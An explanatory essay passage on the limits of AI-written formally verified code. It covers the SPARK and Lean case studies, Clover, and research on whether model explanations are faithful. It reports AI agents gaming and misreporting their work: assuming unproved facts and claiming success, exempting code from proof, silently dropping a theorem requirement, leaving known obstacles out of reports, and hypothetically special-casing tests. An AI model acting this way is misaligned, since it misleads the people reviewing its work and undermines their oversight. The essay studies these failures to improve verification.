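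The first fault was in FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant scheme that comes in several sizes. Part of it packs the bits of a message into a table of numbers. The agent's code always put two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. Packing too few bits causes no overflow, so all the obligations were true. The code also passed the official test cases for the smallest size, and only those for the larger sizes exposed the fault. Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The relevant specification may instead have been missing, since the obligations he mentions for FrodoKEM concern run-time errors, not which bits go where.

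The second defect was in a program for SSH, the protocol that people use to log in to remote computers. After the opening exchange, both computers calculate a set of secret keys by joining four pieces of data and applying a hash function:

```
standard:      HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
agent's code:  HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
```

Here K is the secret the computers have just agreed on, H is a fingerprint of the opening exchange, X is a letter that distinguishes the keys, and `||` joins the pieces. The agent had swapped H and X. The joined data has the same length in either order, so the swap could not cause a run-time error, but the resulting hash is completely different.

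The opening exchange still worked because it depends on H, not on the derived keys. The fault appeared when the agent's program incorrectly decrypted its first encrypted packet from OpenSSH, an independent implementation. A test that ran the program only against a copy of itself would presumably have passed, since both copies would have calculated the same wrong keys.

Suppose the agent had justified this code by writing that it "derives each key by hashing the shared secret, the exchange hash, the key's letter and the session identifier, as the standard requires". That sentence would fit either line above. Even a reviewer who knew the standard well could approve it, because prose often leaves out details like the order of the pieces. The formal proof would not have helped the reviewer either, since it was about something else.

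Philipp also found comments in the generated code that contradicted the code. GNATprove, the SPARK verifier, ignores comments, so a module can pass every check with a false explanation at the top of the file. Readers may trust that explanation more because the module is "verified".

A stronger specification would not necessarily have caught the swapped fields. If the agent had misread the standard and written the wrong order into both the specification and the code, GNATprove would have proved that they agreed. Philipp wants standards bodies to publish machine-readable specifications alongside the English text. The correct order would then come from outside the project, and swapping the fields in the code would leave a proof obligation that nobody could prove.

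### False reports of success

In both cases the proofs were at least valid. In an early version of another scheme, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it used a command that tells GNATprove to assume a fact without proof, and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the agent's instructions now forbid using the command in this way. Zhao and colleagues had already seen models do much the same in Verus and Lean.

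The behaviour came back in another form when the agent began to mark code as outside SPARK, which exempts it from proof. Philipp could not ban this because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs the exemption, so he relies on the written instructions and human review. The statement that "all obligations are proved" may therefore mean that the agent proved the obligations or that it reduced their number.

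Ordinary correctness proofs don't cover some security properties. For example, a program might check a password letter by letter and stop at the first wrong one. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right, so an attacker who measures the time can guess the password piece by piece. Philipp's team used two timing tools to look for such leaks. The tools can miss a leak that their runs don't trigger, so he lists these results as validated rather than proved.

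### A buffer overflow below the proof

A program can also fail because of software underneath it. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean, and proved theorems about it. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* sums up the announcement as a claim that lean-zip is correct from end to end and free of implementation bugs. One of the main theorems is that, for any data d smaller than 1 GB,

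decompress(compress(d)) = d.

This guarantee is useful but narrower than the announcement. A program that never changed the data, and so saved no space, would also satisfy it, though other proofs about lean-zip cover the compression format. The guarantee applies only to files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, while an attacker would send a file made in some other way.

In April 2026, the post's author had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up if it learned that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried over 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is impressive because this kind of software has a long history of them. It did find two other faults.

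One fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. An archive records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip used that number without checking it. If a 156-byte file listed a size of several exabytes, lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file.

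The more serious fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, the extra 24 being for a header. It did this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If an archive gave its size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then read the contents of the file into them. Overwriting memory in this way is a classic route for attackers. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and when the post appeared a fix was awaiting approval.

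The summation program had the same problem on a small scale, since its proof assumed integers of unlimited size. In lean-zip, the overflow was in the runtime, outside the program that the agents had proved things about. The proofs assumed that the runtime worked correctly, so the fault could corrupt memory while the proved program ran, even though the proofs were valid. The kernel fault of July 2026 was different because it let Lean accept an invalid proof.

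A proof about machine code would have had to account for this sum. The programs in Anthropic's project are statically linked, which means that the supporting libraries are part of the file, and the theorem covers whatever the processor executes. SPARK proofs cover only the source code, and Philipp acknowledges that a bug in the unverified compiler could invalidate them. Proofs about machine code still depend on an accurate model of the processor and operating system, but that model is the same for every program and so gets more scrutiny.

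### "Verified" compared with the theorem

Keles wants people to say which properties of which program someone has proved, instead of calling software "formally verified". He thinks the phrase did little harm when verification was so laborious that researchers staked their reputations on it. Readers could assume that the theorem was worth proving and that other people would eventually build on the work and find the mistakes. Neither assumption is safe now that models produce verified software in bulk.

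Keles also trusts a bug report more readily than a proof, because a mistake in any definition a theorem relies on can make the theorem worthless without any visible sign.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of one of the company's software kits, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and recommend the method for finding more, but they do not think it shows that the rest of the code is correct. Claude had written the model, and a proof about a model carries over to the code only if the two behave alike. If the model leaves something out, running the code can still confirm a bug found in it, but no comparable test can confirm that a proof about the model holds for the code.

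Anthropic is fairly open about this gap in FlashProve, which it released in November 2026. FlashProve lets a customer check that a particular language model produced a particular reply, so that a provider cannot quietly substitute a cheaper model. The developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound. However, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the protocol exists as a paper, as Lean definitions and as a running program, and Anthropic does not promise that the three agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare the versions. A separate verifier written in Lean narrows the gap because the theorem applies to it directly, and it gave the same answers as the faster everyday verifier on every test.

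All of this is consistent with Kleppmann's point that a checker will reject an invalid proof. Kleppmann also wrote that he would take AI-generated code with a proof over handcrafted code "any day". Whether that would be the right choice for the SSH program depends on which theorem its proof establishes. When a model tells its user "I have proved this correct", it is making an English claim about a formal result, and no proof checker tests whether the claim matches the result.

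### Checking whether code, comments and specification agree

*Clover* (2024), an early system by Sun, Sheng and colleagues, checks three descriptions of the same function against each other: the code, the formal annotations such as preconditions and postconditions, and the *docstring*, a short English account of what the function does. A docstring such as "returns the largest element of the array" doesn't explain why the loop finds that element. Clover therefore tests English that someone might use to choose a theorem, but not an explanation that might guide its proof.

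The method rests on the idea that if two descriptions contain the same information, one can rebuild either from the other. It used OpenAI's GPT-4, long since surpassed, and the Dafny verifier. A program has to pass six checks:

| Start from | Compare with | Check |
|---|---|---|
| code | annotations | Dafny proves that the code satisfies the annotations |
| annotations | code | GPT-4 writes new code, which must give the same outputs on a set of inputs |
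| docstring | code | GPT-4 writes new code, which must give the same outputs on a set of inputs |
| docstring | annotations | GPT-4 writes new annotations, and Dafny must prove them equivalent to the old ones |
| annotations | docstring | GPT-4 writes a new docstring and judges whether it means the same as the old one |
| code | docstring | GPT-4 writes a new docstring and judges whether it means the same as the old one |

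The other checks can catch specifications that are too weak for the first check to be useful. For example, Dafny would accept the summation program with the postcondition s ≥ n. Given only that postcondition, GPT-4 might write a program that returns n. For n = 2, the original program returns 3 and the new one returns 2, so the second check fails. Given the docstring "adds up the numbers from 1 to n", GPT-4 would write the postcondition s = n(n+1)/2, which is not equivalent to s ≥ n, so the fourth check fails too.

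Sun and colleagues wrote a set of textbook-level Dafny programs to test Clover, which accepted 87% of the correct programs and rejected all the incorrect ones. On a second set, written by other people, it accepted 89% of the correct programs and found six incorrect ones. These are good results for a model of that age, but the programs were short, and comparing outputs on a few inputs would be a weaker test for complicated code.

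Clover also requires each description to determine a single result for every input, which many reasonable specifications do not do. If a function must return the position of a number in a list and the number occurs twice, either position may be acceptable. The theorems about the 123 libraries would fall far short of this requirement, because knowing that an image decoder never crashes is not enough to determine what it outputs.

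The main weakness is that the docstring, the annotations and the code can agree and all be wrong. If an agent misreads the SSH standard and writes K, X, H in all three, Dafny proves the code correct, GPT-4 rebuilds each description faithfully from the others, and all six checks can pass. Clover has nothing else to compare the descriptions with, because it assumes that it starts with a precise and correct English description. That assumption is reasonable if a person has written the docstring with care, but much less so if one model produces all three descriptions from a vague request, which is how people increasingly use coding agents.

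A less explicit docstring might work better here. If it said only "derives the key as the SSH standard requires", GPT-4 would have to supply the order itself when it rebuilt the code. If it supplied the correct order instead of repeating the original mistake, the outputs would differ and Clover would reject the program.

Theorem's lf-lean later used a stricter version of the same idea. It replaced the language model's judgement with a formal proof that the two texts were equivalent, which was possible because both were formal. Clark Barrett, one of Clover's authors, now helps lead &Truth, a start-up that aims to verify software in Lean. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone still has to write down how an application should behave before such a system can prove anything about it.

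Philipp suggests keeping the English standard but having several agents read it independently. Each would write its own program and its own tests, and any disagreement would point to a possible misreading. Engineers tried this with human teams decades ago, calling it *N-version programming*, and mostly considered it too expensive. Agents make it cheap enough to try again. Philipp has not yet done so, and he says how often independent agents would make the same mistake is an open question.

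## Whether an explanation reports how the model chose its code

Clover's six checks and Philipp's proposed independent readings compare a program with descriptions of what it does, so they would give the same result whether the agent had reasoned its way to the program or copied it. Process faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reports how the model arrived at its output, needs other tests. These are hard to design because nobody can look up a model's real reasons and compare them with its explanation. Three studies from 2026 found indirect ways to test it, but none had a model explain code it had written.

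### Training the hidden states and not the words

At each word of a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, which it uses to predict the next word. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) tried to use these states to tie explanations to the truth. In their code experiment, published in June 2026, they gave small models short functions, such as a selection sort. The models had to write an explanation and tags for properties such as the type of algorithm and its time complexity (how running time grows with input size). The researchers also supplied the correct tags.

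The training minimised a sum of two terms:

total loss = text loss + λ × consistency loss

The text loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each next word of the training text. For the consistency loss, a simple classifier must predict the correct tags from the average of the hidden states across the explanation. The number λ sets how much the consistency loss counts.

The training worked as measured by the classifier, which predicted 98.6% of the tags correctly, compared with 28.6% without the consistency loss. In a rerun with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it got all of them right. But only about 18% of the explanations stated the right time complexity, while guessing among the three options would have gotten 33%. For a selection sort, the model correctly tagged the running time as O(n²), meaning that it grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation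 began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the time as O(n). Another explanation described a test for prime numbers as a binary search.

The training objective allowed this because neither term rewarded a true explanation. Each hidden state depends on everything earlier in the text, so the states at the words of an explanation can also hold information about the function above it. The classifier only needs that information to be present in the average of those states, whatever the words are. Only the text loss depended on the words, and the researchers had deliberately trained the models on explanations of other functions. A model that kept O(n²) in its hidden states while writing about the sum of a list therefore did well on both terms. The mismatched training text may also be why the result was below chance, since an explanation of a different algorithm tends to state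 a different complexity.

Increasing λ from 1 to 10,000 made no difference. The classifier had learned its task within the first pass through the training data, so the consistency loss was almost zero and stayed very small even when multiplied by 10,000. Ananthula and Kumarappan also argue that a loss on hidden states cannot influence the generated text at all. That seems slightly too strong, because the same weights produce the hidden states and the text, but the consistency loss contains no information about which words would be right. They suggest rewarding the generated text when it agrees with the checker.

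Ananthula and Kumarappan call an explanation "unfaithful" when it and the tags refer to different algorithms. This mismatch makes the explanation inaccurate, but it does not show how the model chose the tags. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing how a model reaches its answer. A tiny model learned to state a conclusion after an explanation, and with ordinary training it always stated the right one. The researchers then replaced the hidden states across the explanation with those from a different example. The conclusion changed to match in only 31% of cases, so the model was mostly getting its answer from somewhere other than the explanation. After consistency training, the conclusion matched the substituted states in 73% to 89% of cases.

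They also tried the method on Lean proofs. GPT-2 received a small theorem, a proof and an English comment on the proof. The classifier had to predict from GPT-2's hidden states at the comment whether Lean accepts the proof, and it was always right when the comments were true. The researchers then attached discouraging comments to valid proofs and reassuring ones to broken proofs, and the classifier followed the comment every time. It had learned to recognise what the comment claimed, which doesn't help determine whether the claim is true. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to detect bad justifications from hidden states.

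Very little of this applies directly to large models. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current large models. Ananthula and Kumarappan found that a GPT-2 with general training beforehand did no better than one without, and they conclude that lack of capacity did not cause the failure. But both versions were the same size, and both learned from mismatched explanations. Large coding models learn from comments and documentation that mostly fit the code. The Gemini and Claude models in the earlier cases usually described the right program and went wrong on a condition or a library function, so the 18% does not indicate their error rate. The reasoning about the objective still applies to large models, because even if a model's hidden states contain correct information, its explanation may not.

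### Predicting a model's next answer

Large models did much better in a test from February 2026. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that if an explanation reveals the criteria behind a decision, it should help an observer predict the model's decision in a similar case. They tested this in four steps, here with an example about heart disease:

1. A model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains the decision.
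2. The researchers choose another patient from the same data set who differs in at most two characteristics, such as age.
3. A second model predicts what the first will decide about the new patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model decides about the new patient, which settles whether the predictions were right.

If a change of age alone reverses the decision, age mattered, and a faithful explanation of the first decision should have indicated that. The score for a set of explanations is the share of the possible improvement that they achieve:

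(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or a third. The score is a net figure, since an explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

The researchers ran the test on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, which newer models have since replaced. They used 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, raising accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations fixed about a third of the wrong predictions.

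Some of this help could come from general knowledge of heart disease that any competent model has. Mayne and colleagues therefore had other models that had reached the same answers explain the same decisions. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide.

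Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that models have such knowledge. They argue that a model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to information about how it produced the answer. The result of the comparison with other models' explanations suggests that a model's account of itself is not pure invention, but introspection isn't needed to explain it. The same tendencies that led a model to weigh age heavily could also lead it to write about age. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per case, so some of the apparent failures may be random variation.

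In the test, some explanations still misled all five of the models making predictions. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that one should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the stated principle can't have been the whole reason. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

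When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 40% more common if the two cases differed in education, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble expressing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than trying to hide a social bias.

A similar test could be run on code. Suppose an agent says it checks an index before reading a character because the read could otherwise fall outside the string. If that was its reason, it should also check the index first in a similar loop. The test would not measure whether the code is right, because an agent that never checks its indices and says it considers such checks unnecessary would also be predictable.

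### Rewarding models for disclosure

Training can also target the words of an explanation. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues trained two open eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, this way in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026). The models answered short questions about everyday reasoning. One asks why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and offers helpfulness or a wish to take the credit as answers. The researchers inserted a word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. If the model's answer changes, the word influenced it, and the explanation should mention the word. Otherwise, the explanation should leave it out. In other questions, the researchers inserted a hint, such as that the user's teacher believes the answer is A.

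The model received a reward of 1 when its explanation mentioned an influential insertion or omitted an irrelevant one, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the data were influential, so a model that mentioned every insertion would earn the reward only half the time.

Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between influence and mention, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Training raised it from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66, depending on the model and the kind of insertion, and it reached 0.69 on questions from a collection not used in training. The training carried over much less well from one kind of insertion to the other. Llama, trained only on inserted words, scored 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no carryover.

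The models were also trained, with ordinary supervised training, to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, with correlations above 0.5 for inserted words. But when asked to explain a decision, they often failed to mention the insertion or wrote that it had no effect. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence on its answer without learning to mention it when explaining that answer. Codex showed a similar gap when it compared two designs for Monad and didn't warn that one was unsafe.

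The size of the improvement is uncertain. Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential insertions before training began and did not update the labels as the models changed. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the models' decisions shifting towards the old labels. Their software also looked only for forms of the inserted word, so it could have missed a paraphrase.

The training also made the explanations shorter, especially when the model detected no influence. This makes sense under the reward, because a model that writes less is less likely to mention something irrelevant by accident, but a single missing bound can make a justification incomplete. Rewarding models for reporting their process could therefore make their explanations more honest but less useful to a prover.

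### When the process matters for a proof

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments that people can evaluate, whether or not they describe how the model reached its decision. A prover would use them this way anyway, since a valid invariant works even if the model copied the code and found the invariant afterwards. But a sincere report such as "I changed `<` to `<=` because a test failed" gives no reason why `<=` is right. Explanations that report the model's process more faithfully would therefore not, by that alone, give provers better proof skeletons.

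Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which is too strong for an explanation that only guides a proof, because the proof checker will reject any step that doesn't follow. The claim is much more plausible where people act on the explanation without checking it, or where the model has left out something the theorem does not cover.

An explanation may omit a weakness that the model noticed. For example, a model writing the 32-bit version of the summation program might work out that the sum overflows when n is above 92,681, decide that nobody will need such large numbers, and not mention it. If the theorem is about 32-bit numbers, the prover will be stuck, perhaps for days, on an obligation that it cannot prove, when one sentence about the overflow could have shown that the theorem needed a precondition. If the theorem assumes unlimited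 integers, the proof will succeed even though the program still overflows for large n.

Shortcuts are worse because the explanation may describe the program the model was supposed to write instead of the one it wrote. An agent that can't make a general routine pass its tests might add special cases that return the expected answers. It could then explain the general routine correctly but leave out the special cases. Trying to prove full correctness would expose the problem, but proving that the program never crashes would not. An agent can also take shortcuts in the proof, as Philipp's agent did when it told the verifier to assume what it could not prove and then reported success.

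The work may also be unfinished, as when Claude dropped the requirement about programs that run forever from the CertiCoq theorem without reporting it. Paraskevopoulou needed to know that something was missing and why, and she could not have learned this from the finished proof or from an accurate explanation of it.

In all these cases, the explanation only needs to include the facts the model has come across that would change what the reader does next. It could omit nearly everything about how the model chose its code.

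### Obstacles missing from agents' reports

Recent models do not reliably report what they know about their own work. OpenAI announced two new models in November 2026 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to OpenAI's safety report on them, the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

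Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* reports that the omissions became more frequent in two tests. In one example, the model did not mention that the file it was supposed to edit was missing. Clubic does not report how often such omissions happened, and the tests don't establish why they did. A model might be concealing a failure, or it might have learned to write short reports about what it achieved.

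Suppose a team asks an agent to verify a module against a specification file that is missing. The agent writes its own specification from the code, proves that the code meets it, and reports that the module meets its specification, without mentioning the missing file. Every step of the proof may be valid, but a specification that a model derives from a function's code tends to repeat the function's bugs, as Ding and colleagues found with the C compiler. The team would believe it had a proof of its own requirements, and only a statement that the file was missing could have corrected that belief.

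OpenAI reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex. This suggests that the models can often report an obstacle but don't do so by default. But a model may not follow such instructions every time, as the errors in Meta's certificates showed.

Reviewers can find many obstacles without relying on the model's report. An attempt to open a missing file leaves an error in the agent's log. Software can also list every fact that a proof assumes, every piece of code exempt from verification and every change to a theorem's statement, and a reviewer can compare that list with the report. This would have caught the assumptions of Philipp's agent and Claude's change to the CertiCoq theorem. It would not reveal that a model had noticed the overflow at 92,682 and failed to report it, unless the model had written the thought down.
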